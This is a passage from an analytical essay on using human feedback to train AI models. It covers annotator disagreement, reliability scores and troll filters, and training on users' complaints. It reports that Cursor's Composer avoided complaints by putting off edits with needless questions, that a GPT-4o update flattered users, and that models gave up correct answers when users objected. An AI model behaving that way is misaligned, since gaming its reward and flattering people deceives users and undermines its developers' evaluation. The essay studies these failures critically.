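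Poor performance can also cause conflict. People are more likely to quarrel when a project is failing, and members of a failing team may remember more conflict than there was. The data give this explanation some support. The correlation for task conflict was only −0.03 when studies measured conflict before performance, compared with −0.17 when they measured both at once, but that difference disappeared when Yuan and colleagues considered several features of the studies together. The correlation was also more negative when team members rated their own performance, and this finding was more robust. The correlation was still −0.08 when they didn't rate their own performance, so biased memories don't fully explain it.

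The two kinds of research also define success differently. The students only had to choose the right candidate and had no fixed time limit, so the extra 11 minutes of discussion did not count against them. A working team also has to meet deadlines and get along afterwards. In the meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, task conflict had a correlation of −0.21 with general team effectiveness but +0.19 with the quality of decisions. The positive correlation fits the experiments, but it comes from only eight samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67.

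How people handle a disagreement also matters. *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) combined 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and separated the conflict members perceived from how they responded to it, such as by discussing it openly, competing or avoiding the subject. These responses explained 13% of the variation in performance beyond what perceived conflict explained.

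Perhaps the most important difference is that the students all wanted the same thing. They disagreed about which candidate was best, but none of them gained if a particular one won. Managers who disagree about strategy often have conflicting aims as well. For example, each may stand to gain or lose a budget.

### Annotators who never meet

In the pilot experiment, dissent helped because people answered one another, which annotators usually can't do. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people independently label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the turns. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) had three annotators independently choose the better of two explanations in each of 1,200 pairs. A dissenting vote in such data can change the total, but it can't prompt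 the other annotators to look at the responses again.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) notes that people often settle ambiguous cases by discussing them. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a team that labelled hostile language about autistic people. Discussion helped the annotators understand one another's views and notice their own biases. They also saw how hard it was to separate "anti-autistic" from "ableist" speech, and proposed simpler labels. This is encouraging, but the researchers observed better understanding, which doesn't necessarily mean the labels were more accurate.

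Discussion can also spread errors, which the pilot experiment doesn't show. If one annotator persuades two others of something false, the data contain the same mistake three times and look unanimous, so a majority vote can't correct it. Moscovici's experiment with confederates showed that persistence alone can spread an error. Developers who let annotators talk should therefore record each annotator's private vote before and after the discussion to see who changed their mind.

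### Different facts or different aims

The students knew that their question had a correct answer. Feedback on an AI system is sometimes similar. In the pet example, one annotator might be a vet who knows which of the methods in Response B injure animals. Another might have noticed that the user's dog has bitten someone. If the annotators talked, they would all judge from the same facts, and some votes would probably change.

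Other disagreements would remain however long people talked. Suppose everyone has and accepts the same facts, but seven people think a chatbot should never help anyone hit an animal, and three think adults should decide for themselves. There is no hidden profile to solve. Discussion could still help them understand each other or find a third response that all of them accept. But if the three simply give in, the group will agree without having a more accurate picture of what its members value.

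Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues catalogued involved unclear prompts or false responses, and annotators could resolve many of these through discussion. But the most common cause was response length, and annotators who disagree about length usually haven't made a mistake that discussion could correct.

### An experiment that would test the transfer

None of these studies tested whether dissent among annotators leads to better training data. An experiment could do so in five steps:

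1. Ask people to compare pairs of responses privately. Include questions with checkable answers and questions about values, and give each person only some of the relevant facts.
2. Use these votes to form groups of three, some unanimous and some divided, choosing at random among people who voted the same way.
3. Randomly assign each group to reconsider alone, to read one another's votes and written reasons, or to discuss the responses.
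4. Have everyone vote again in private, immediately and a week later.
5. Train a reward model on the votes from each condition, spending the same amount on each, and compare the models.

For factual questions, the researchers could score the votes and the reward models against the correct answers. For value questions, they would need a separate group of people who had seen all the facts and had time to think. The standard should be how this group's votes divide, rather than which response gets the most votes. If 30% of the group still prefer Response B, a discussion that leaves all its participants in favour of A has made the data worse.

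It would be most informative to know whether divided groups improve more than unanimous ones, and under which conditions. If they do so only when they talk, keeping the votes of dissenters who worked alone won't bring the benefit that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found. Developers might still keep those votes because they represent people's values, but not as a way to improve judgment. If reading other people's reasons works as well as talking, annotators could write a sentence or two giving their reasons instead of meeting, much as participants in the Habermas Machine study criticised a draft without talking to each other.

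Written reasons would also be far cheaper. The groups with dissent took about 26 minutes per decision, or 77 minutes of paid time for three people. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take nearly 13,000 paid hours. Even if discussion worked best, developers could probably afford it only for a few important comparisons on which the private votes were split.

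## Can a filter tell a troll from a sincere dissenter?

Discussion and written reasons cost money, so developers usually judge annotators by their votes alone. The standard approach is to trust people whose votes match everyone else's. Trolls, who give feedback in bad faith, tend to score badly on this test, but so do honest people with unusual views.

### Scoring people against an inferred truth

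The approach began with medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer recorded a patient's details wrongly when nobody knew the true answers. Their model estimates the truth and the error rates together. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, describe how this works for yes-or-no labels:

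1. Take the majority's label for each item as the truth.
2. Measure how often each annotator matches it.
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to annotators who matched it more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Crowd-BT* applies the same idea to comparisons between two responses. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator a quality score, η (eta), which is the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference. They then added it to the Bradley-Terry model:

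P(annotator picks A) = η × P(A preferred to B) + (1 − η) × P(B preferred to A)

If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If η is 0.5, the annotator picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so their votes have no effect. If η is close to 0, each of their votes for A counts as evidence for B. Researchers still use Crowd-BT as a baseline, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

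Reading votes backwards is sensible when there is a truth to recover. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, a label from someone who is right with probability p provides this many bits of information:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Someone who is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information per label. So does someone who is right 10% of the time, because a developer who knows this can reverse their answers. Someone who is right half the time provides no information. Raykar and Yu therefore use the word "spammer" only for people whose labels have no relation to the truth, not for people who are reliably wrong.

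However, a low score doesn't show an annotator's motive. Chen and colleagues describe annotators with η near 0 as malicious or poorly informed. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) calls both groups malicious, including people who misunderstood the task.

### A vote that counts for the other side

In these models, a vote from someone who is right with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds that their chosen response is better. The vote adds ln 9, or about 2.2, when p is 90% and subtracts the same amount when p is 10%, so a vote from someone who is right only 10% of the time counts for the other response.

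Suppose the ten annotators in the pet example work on a project made up entirely of similar prompts. Seven usually prefer refusals. The other three believe that adults should decide for themselves, and usually prefer direct answers. The model starts from majority labels, so it scores the seven at 90% and the three at 10%. The table shows how the treatment of the three votes for B affects the result, starting from even odds:

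| How the model treats the three dissenters | Log odds in favour of A | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| As reliable as the others (90%) | 8.8 | about 6,600 to 1 |
| As random clickers (50%) | 15.4 | about 4.8 million to 1 |
| As people who get things backwards (10%) | 22.0 | about 3.5 billion to 1 |

In the last row, the three votes for B add about 6.6 to the case for A, so B would have fared better if the dissenters had not voted.

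The model makes this error because it assumes each pair has one true answer, so it can represent dissenters only as wrong about that answer, not as having different values. It also assumes annotators make errors independently, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. People who share a conviction don't vote independently, so the model counts one shared belief as three separate pieces of evidence.

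The model reverses dissenters' votes only if they oppose the majority on most items. Suppose only 20 of their 100 comparisons concern refusals, and they match the majority on 10% of those and 90% of the rest. Their overall agreement is then 74%, and each vote has a weight of about 1.05 instead of 2.2. They lose about half their influence even on factual questions, which they answer as accurately as anyone else.

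Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which an annotator's reliability varies with the type of prompt. Such a model could restore the dissenters' influence on factual questions, but it might again score them at 10% on refusals. Models in which people differ in their preferences, rather than in how much they err, avoid this problem. Tian and Zhu developed an early model for questions with several reasonable answers, where workers may form groups around each answer, in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*.

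Whether it is reasonable to assume one truth depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about facts, and exercising authority on behalf of the wider population. Coyne recommends dividing an annotation task into separate questions and choosing the appropriate role for each. In the pet example, a reliability score would make sense if annotators were providing evidence about whether a method injures dogs. But if they are deciding on the public's behalf whether a chatbot should describe the method, a minority vote is not an error.

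### Meta's helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta AI (2022) tested troll filters directly in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They created a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which a model learns from users' labels whether messages are safe or unsafe. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled, assigned about ten to each imaginary user, and made half the users trolls and the other half "helpers", who always gave the correct label.

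The standard troll reversed 80% of its labels. A "lazy" troll assigned labels at random, and a "safe" troll marked everything safe. A "gaslight" troll submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and marked them all safe.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts and, for each part, trained a model on the others and used it to predict that part's labels. One method removed each example on which the user and the model disagreed, and another removed all of a user's examples if the two disagreed too often. A third combined these by removing the worst users entirely and then the suspicious examples from everyone else. A softer version, Soft PURR, scored each example partly by how trustworthy the same user's other examples were.

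The table shows the final classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally:

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
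| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect troll removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues concluded that a filter should consider a user's whole record. The combined method supports this. Against standard trolls, however, removing whole users worked less well than removing single examples, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

None of the methods improved on unfiltered training against gaslight trolls, and all those in the table except perfect removal made the classifier worse. One likely reason is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Failure to spot the trolls doesn't fully explain the results, because removing users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples without removing any from helpers, yet produced the classifier with the highest error rate.

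The filters also removed a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed came from trolls. Filtering was still worthwhile because it cut error from 31% to 12%. But half the users were trolls, and with fewer of them, filtering would reduce error less and remove more honest users' examples.

SafetyMix contains no sincere dissenters, which is its main limitation for this question. Every helper agrees with the official label. Someone who honestly believes that no message should count as unsafe would leave the same record as a safe troll, so even a perfect score on the benchmark wouldn't show that a filter could tell them apart.

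Ju and colleagues also tested their methods on real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 31% of the users' messages as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. The researchers asked three crowdworkers whether each of 527 messages was a good response, and used the majority's answer to label messages as troll-like or not. Soft PURR identified troll-like messages better than a filter that evaluated each message separately. But a sincere user who swore at the chatbot after a bad answer could easily have counted as a troll, so this test measured conduct more than bad faith.

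### When trolls are in the majority

The SafetyMix filters rely on helpers agreeing with one another, so a large group of coordinated trolls could overwhelm them. To get around this, Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed having several users rate each message and using a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort the messages into two clusters by their pattern of ratings. The method also estimates how each user tends to label each cluster, so if one camp of users consistently labels messages the opposite way from the other, it can use both camps' ratings.

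In simulations, five of 50 users rated each of 200 messages. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. When 90% were trolls who mostly answered at random, it was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The ratings alone cannot show which cluster is safe, because swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" turns every troll into a helper and vice versa. Ilagan assumed that the larger cluster was safe, since a decent chatbot should produce mostly safe messages, and acknowledged that "trust has to be put somewhere". No similar assumption is available for comparisons between two responses, because before anyone votes, A is as likely to be better as B.

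Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues face the same ambiguity when training simulated robots in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026). Their method gives each expert a trust value, which multiplies the gap between two options' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the value is positive, the method follows the expert's votes. If it is close to zero, the method ignores them, and if it is negative, the method reverses them. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves the predicted votes unchanged. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that opposite values can explain the same behaviour.

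Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts with equal trust in everyone, so the larger camp determines which way the scores first move, and the trust values then adapt to those scores. In synthetic tests where reliable experts were the majority, it chose the correct direction about 99% of the time. But if seven people prefer refusals and three prefer direct answers, the method would end up assigning low trust to the three.

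Some filters for language models go further than SafetyMix. According to Hosseini and colleagues, RE-PO estimates how reliable each annotator is and whether each label is correct, while RGPO infers a hidden consensus. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates, for each comparison, the probability that someone recorded it the wrong way round, using features such as the length of the responses. All three still treat a label as unreliable when it departs from an inferred correct answer or consensus.

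### Asking the same person again

A developer can check whether each person's answers are consistent with each other, rather than whether they match the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues applied tests of this kind to PRISM and PluriHarms. Reliability models don't check for self-consistency. Crowd-BT gives a low score to someone who gives the same unpopular answer every time, even though *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* describes the model as giving less weight to "inconsistent annotators".

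Asking annotators the same question more than once can expose random clicking, which helps developers avoid mistaking a sincere dissenter for a careless annotator. But a consistent troll passes just as easily. A troll who always gives the opposite of their real answer would pass more often than an honest person who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Another test, from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

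In one of their examples, people had to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these rates but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. Since it isn't the capital, only 60% do, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and the method picks it.

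Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups.

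The rule could therefore help a minority that knows something others don't. In the pet example, it might keep a vet's vote against a dangerous method from being discounted, if most people underestimate how many voters share the vet's view. It doesn't help in the same way with values. If people expect 20% to prefer direct answers and 30% do, they have underestimated the minority's size, but this doesn't make the minority right.

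Trolls can exploit the rule too. Suppose 5% of honest users prefer a cruel reply and everyone predicts it will get 5% of the vote. If trolls make up 15% of voters and all vote for it, its share rises to 19%. The rule then selects the cruel reply, even though 81% voted against it.

Prelec and colleagues recognise that people might submit dishonest predictions to help their favourite answer. They suggest a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. In this example, the system would reward the trolls' votes, because the cruel reply is more common than predicted.

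### Returning several answers

All the methods that choose a single answer need a reason to favour one camp. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, avoid this requirement by looking for a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. They assume that a fraction α of the data is trustworthy and assume nothing about the rest, which could come from an adversary.

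A single answer may be impossible when α, the fraction of the data that is trustworthy, is one half or less. Two groups of ratings might have exactly the same shape, but with one centred on 2 and the other on 8. If one group is fake, nothing in the ratings shows which. But a method can return both 2 and 8 as candidates. Fake data that closely resembles the real data can't move the estimate far, and fake data that differs greatly forms a separate cluster. The number of candidates needed depends on α rather than on the amount of data. In favourable cases it is about 1/α, which is three or four if 30% of the data is trustworthy.

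A list of candidate answers suits sincere disagreement better than a reliability score does. Charikar and colleagues show that their approach can recover several real groups from mixed data by treating each group in turn as the trustworthy one. If the majority and the dissenters differ enough, the list can include a candidate for each. But a coordinated group of trolls can also get its own candidate, and the list doesn't show which candidates come from sincere people.

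Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of carefully checked data to choose between candidates. The number of checked examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from four candidates to 16 roughly doubles it. Their proofs cover problems such as estimating averages and finding clusters, so they don't guarantee that the method would work for a large reward model. The guarantee also weakens as the trustworthy share, α, shrinks. For averages, the possible error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α.

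### What voting records leave out

Chen and colleagues propose testing annotators on "gold" pairs, which experts have already labeled. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) also recommends using questions with known answers to detect adversaries. Such tests are the most promising addition to voting records, provided the questions have answers that can be checked. Chen and colleagues also suggest making gold pairs from comparisons on which at least 90% of more than ten annotators agree, but this would make the majority the standard again.

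The table shows what a developer might expect from four annotators on a project about refusals:

| Annotator | Matches the majority on refusals | Repeats their own answers | Gets factual questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicker | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Sincere dissenter | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Troll who reverses everything | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
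| Troll who lies only about refusals | Rarely | Usually | Usually |

Suppose that 1,000 annotators include 20 trolls and 100 sincere dissenters, and that a filter based on agreement flags 19 of the trolls and 90 of the dissenters. Even if it flags nobody else, only 17% of the people it flags are trolls. Suppose the developer then gives the flagged people some factual questions, and 80% of the trolls fail but only 5% of the dissenters do. About 15 trolls and four or five dissenters would fail, so 77% of those who fail are trolls.

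The troll who lies only about refusals would still pass. The 2013 paper warns of crafty adversaries who similarly give wrong answers only to the harder questions. Written reasons can help, because a reason for one vote also bears on others. Someone who says that adults should decide for themselves should also tend to prefer direct answers about risky sports or extreme diets. If they want direct answers only when somebody might get hurt, the developer has grounds for doubt, though not proof. But a troll can invent a principle, vote by it, and use a language model to make the explanation sound convincing.

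A filter can't tell a careful enough troll from a sincere dissenter, and the main harm is then that the minority looks larger than it is. A small trusted sample can help measure the difference. The developer should choose its members at random from the population the model serves and verify their identities. Screening them for agreement, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's contractors, could remove the dissenters the sample is supposed to count.

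Suppose 30% of an open online vote favours B, and the developer also asks 20 trusted people. If 30% of the population really favoured B, the chance that none of the 20 would choose it is less than one in a thousand, so if none does, the developer has good reason to suspect manipulation. If six choose B, the online result is plausible, and the developer can give the minority's view weight without working out which of its online supporters were sincere.

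## Does training on users' frustration improve a model?

A company with a popular chatbot also gets unsolicited feedback when users complain to the chatbot about code that crashes, answers that run too long and answers they didn't want to hear. Training on these complaints has improved models in some experiments and made them worse in others. The result depends a lot on how the developer uses a complaint and whether the reply was actually bad.

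Most of this research concerns dissatisfaction, which is broader than anger. Someone who types "shorter" is dissatisfied but may be perfectly calm.

### From a complaint to a training example

People rarely click rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to the company's internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only 0.6% of the time. A language model classified about 7% of the messages as negative in tone and about 1% as positive.

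A developer can turn such messages into training data in three steps:

1. Have a language model read each message and decide whether it expresses dissatisfaction with the reply before it.
2. Mark that reply as a bad one, so that training makes it less likely.
3. If the message says what the user wanted changed, have a model write a reply that makes the change, and train on that too.

The third step is optional, but it uses much more of the complaint. When the user who demanded a YES or NO complains about getting a sentence, the complaint shows whether the answer was false or too long, which the mark alone doesn't show.

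### Short questions and long ones

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these options in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs, while LMSYS users were mostly trying out chatbots on a public comparison site. The researchers counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, corrected one or asked for something missing.

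To use only the mark, they trained models with KTO, which makes praised replies more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely. To use the content, they had GPT-4o-mini read the request, the original reply and the complaint, and write a better reply. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new reply to the original request.

Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers would improve these models anyway, so the researchers added two controls. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered the same requests without seeing the complaints. In the other, it answered randomly chosen requests. Each control set had 20,000 conversations.

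GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench, where scores can fall below zero:

| Logs | Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS | Marks only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
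| LMSYS | Random requests, new replies | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | Complaint requests, new replies | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | Replies that use the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Marks only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat | Random requests, new replies | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat | Complaint requests, new replies | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
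| WildChat | Replies that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on replies that used the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases, compared with training on random requests. It lowered the WildBench score in all four, by 4 to 24 points, and left Vicuna worse on WildBench than before any training. Training on marks alone also made Vicuna worse on WildBench. Choosing requests that had led to complaints didn't improve WildBench scores either, so knowing where earlier models had failed was of little use.

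One likely reason is that the models learned to answer a request as if the user had already complained. This helps when the complaint is that a chart's axis has no label, but when one person wants a shorter social media profile, the next may prefer the longer one. When a reward model was given both the request and the complaint, it scored the reply that used the complaint above the one written from scratch 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. When it was given only the request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that guesses at unstated wishes does worse.

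The detector was also poor. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed 64% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative. If it did as badly on the training logs, most of the messages it marked as complaints were ordinary follow-ups, and the experiment's results reflect detection errors as much as the effect of training on complaints.

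### Methods that did better

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results in *DRIFT* using complaints from WildChat. They paired each disliked reply with a new one, which the model being trained wrote after reading the complaint, and used DPO to make the new reply more likely than the old. A 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers with another model's, rose from 38% to 47%.

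Some of the second gain came from longer answers. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, and most of that smaller gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied a dissatisfied user. A rival method that replaced the disliked replies with the model's own first attempts ended at 46.2 on WildBench, below the starting score, so the disliked replies seem useful. But they also came from different models, and the comparison didn't include old replies that nobody had complained about.

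Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses the follow-up message as a hint and doesn't need a detector. They trained four models on every follow-up in 14,000 WildChat conversations, and all four models' AlpacaEval scores rose, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. The smallest model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. An irrelevant follow-up should do little damage under this method, because it hardly changes the probability of the words in the earlier reply.

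Precise criticism probably helps most. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on step-by-step critiques of its reasoning. It scored 16 points higher than a model trained only on whether its answers were right. But the critic was another AI model, and few annoyed users explain which step went wrong.

### Dissatisfaction that leaves no trace

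In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector can recognise dissatisfaction that users themselves reported. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply.

The researchers scored detectors by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A detector ranks messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction, and the developer flags everything above some cutoff. Precision is the share of flagged messages whose writers were dissatisfied, and recall is the share of dissatisfied messages that are flagged. A lower cutoff flags more of the dissatisfied messages but usually adds false alarms. AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores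 17.8% on this data.

The best detectors reached an average precision of about 33%, which is 15 percentage points better than guessing. At that level, two of every three flagged messages are false alarms. The users' words sometimes added very little. A small language model scored 33% when it read only the user's message and 32% when it read only the chatbot's reply, without seeing how the user had reacted. GPT-5.1 benefited more from the users' messages, but its best score was only 26%.

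Some of the examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and marked the list as dissatisfying, but the user's next message, "5 more", looks like a request from someone enjoying it.

Nam and colleagues report a much more encouraging figure: their sentiment labels matched human judgment for 85% of negative messages. But those judgments came from researchers reading the messages, not from the developers who wrote them. A reader can easily recognise "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" as a complaint, but can't detect annoyance that a user never expressed. Only about 0.2% of the developers' messages, roughly 70 out of 36,000, were extremely negative, so hardly any of the evidence in this area is about training on open anger.

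Users who complain openly may also differ from those who don't. In English, some of Saito and colleagues' detectors improved when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. The comparison didn't clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the samples were tiny. A developer who trains on visible complaints could end up serving the people whose way of complaining the detector recognises.

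### Learning not to annoy people

A model that loses reward whenever someone complains can earn more by fixing its faults or by avoiding whatever makes people complain. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer model on the reactions of live users. Dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%, and users kept more of the model's edits, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. But a model can also avoid complaints about bad edits by not making edits, and according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Composer learned to put them off by asking unnecessary questions.

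A model can also avoid complaints by flattering users. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also sometimes favour agreeable replies. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and, as OpenAI acknowledged, fuelled their anger.

OpenAI had some warning, because several expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was part of both the training reward and the evaluation before release, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

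*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the GPT‑4o update, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' feedback clicks, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Measuring satisfaction better wouldn't solve the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI system about a personal conflict, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still trusted and preferred the sycophantic system.

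### A failed task and an unwelcome answer

Suppose two users send the same furious message: "This is wrong. Do it again." One had asked for a program, and it crashes. The other had asked whether a business plan would make money, and the chatbot had correctly said it wouldn't. The first user's anger points to a fault that anyone can check by running the program, but the second's may only show that the chatbot was honest.

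A dissatisfaction detector treats the two messages alike. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a bad business plan complain when the chatbot tells them so, and only 5 complain when it praises the plan. Even if every complaint is sincere and no trolls are involved, training on complaints then favours praise, and more data only makes the preference clearer. As in the Bayesian reading of anger, a complaint is evidence of a fault only if faulty replies draw more complaints than sound ones, and here sound replies draw more.

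Using the content of complaints adds a further risk. DRIFT and the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues both depend on how a model answers after seeing the user's objection. If the model gives in to a mistaken objection, training can teach it to give the wrong answer before anyone objects. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models were challenged on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. When Illingworth ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave in, so the weakness isn't inevitable. But the benchmarks in the two training studies don't test whether models give in to mistaken objections.

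Nobody seems to know how many complaints are about sound but unwelcome answers. Refusals, one kind of unwelcome answer, made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled, and their share did not differ meaningfully between replies that drew complaints and other replies. Praise was also a problem, because users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests.

People may also argue with a chatbot less than they would with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI system tried to change participants' minds. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI system argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person, apparently because they thought the system couldn't be persuaded. They were also more likely to change their minds. When told that the system could be persuaded, people argued more. Complaints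 about unwelcome answers might therefore become more common if users noticed that complaining changed the answers.

Many complaints fit neither type. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analyses 621 cases of dissatisfaction with AI models that handle speech and other audio. About 57% were about the quality of the conversation, such as replies with too much detail, while 24% were about failures to carry out a task. How much detail is too much is partly a matter of taste, so a reply that one user complains about may suit another.

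### Training on each kind of anger

An experiment could compare the two kinds of anger directly:

1. Collect angry complaints about replies that experts or automatic tests can check. Sort them by whether the reply was faulty, and match the two groups for topic, length and how angry the users sound.
2. Train one copy of a model on complaints about faulty replies, a second on complaints about sound replies, a third on the natural mixture and a fourth on ordinary follow-ups.
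3. Do this once with only the marks and once with the content of the complaints.
4. Measure how well each copy performs new tasks and how often new users complain about it. Then object to its answers, and count how often it abandons a correct answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

The last step needs both counts, because a model that never changed its mind would look admirably firm on the first.

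If the first copy gets better at its tasks and still keeps its correct answers when users object, developers have good reason to check complaints before training on them. If the second draws fewer complaints but abandons more correct answers, a falling complaint rate is a poor sign of progress. But the first copy might start giving in too easily, since every objection in its training data was justified. Developers would need to add conversations in which an angry user is wrong and the model politely keeps its answer.

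## What discarding dissent and hostility does to a model

Developers who check complaints before training on them, or who filter annotators' votes, will discard some of that feedback. Doing so always changes the dataset, but it may not change the model much. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering flipped 18.6% of harm labels, and Chua and colleagues counted the acceptable answers that a single winner leaves out, but both groups only recounted labels and trained no model. Other researchers have trained models with and without minority votes or hostile text, and their results depend heavily on what they removed and when.

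### Minority votes on hate speech

HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the crowdworkers disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. They also disagreed about 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they split only between "hateful" and "offensive", so all three objected to the post but differed about how bad it was.

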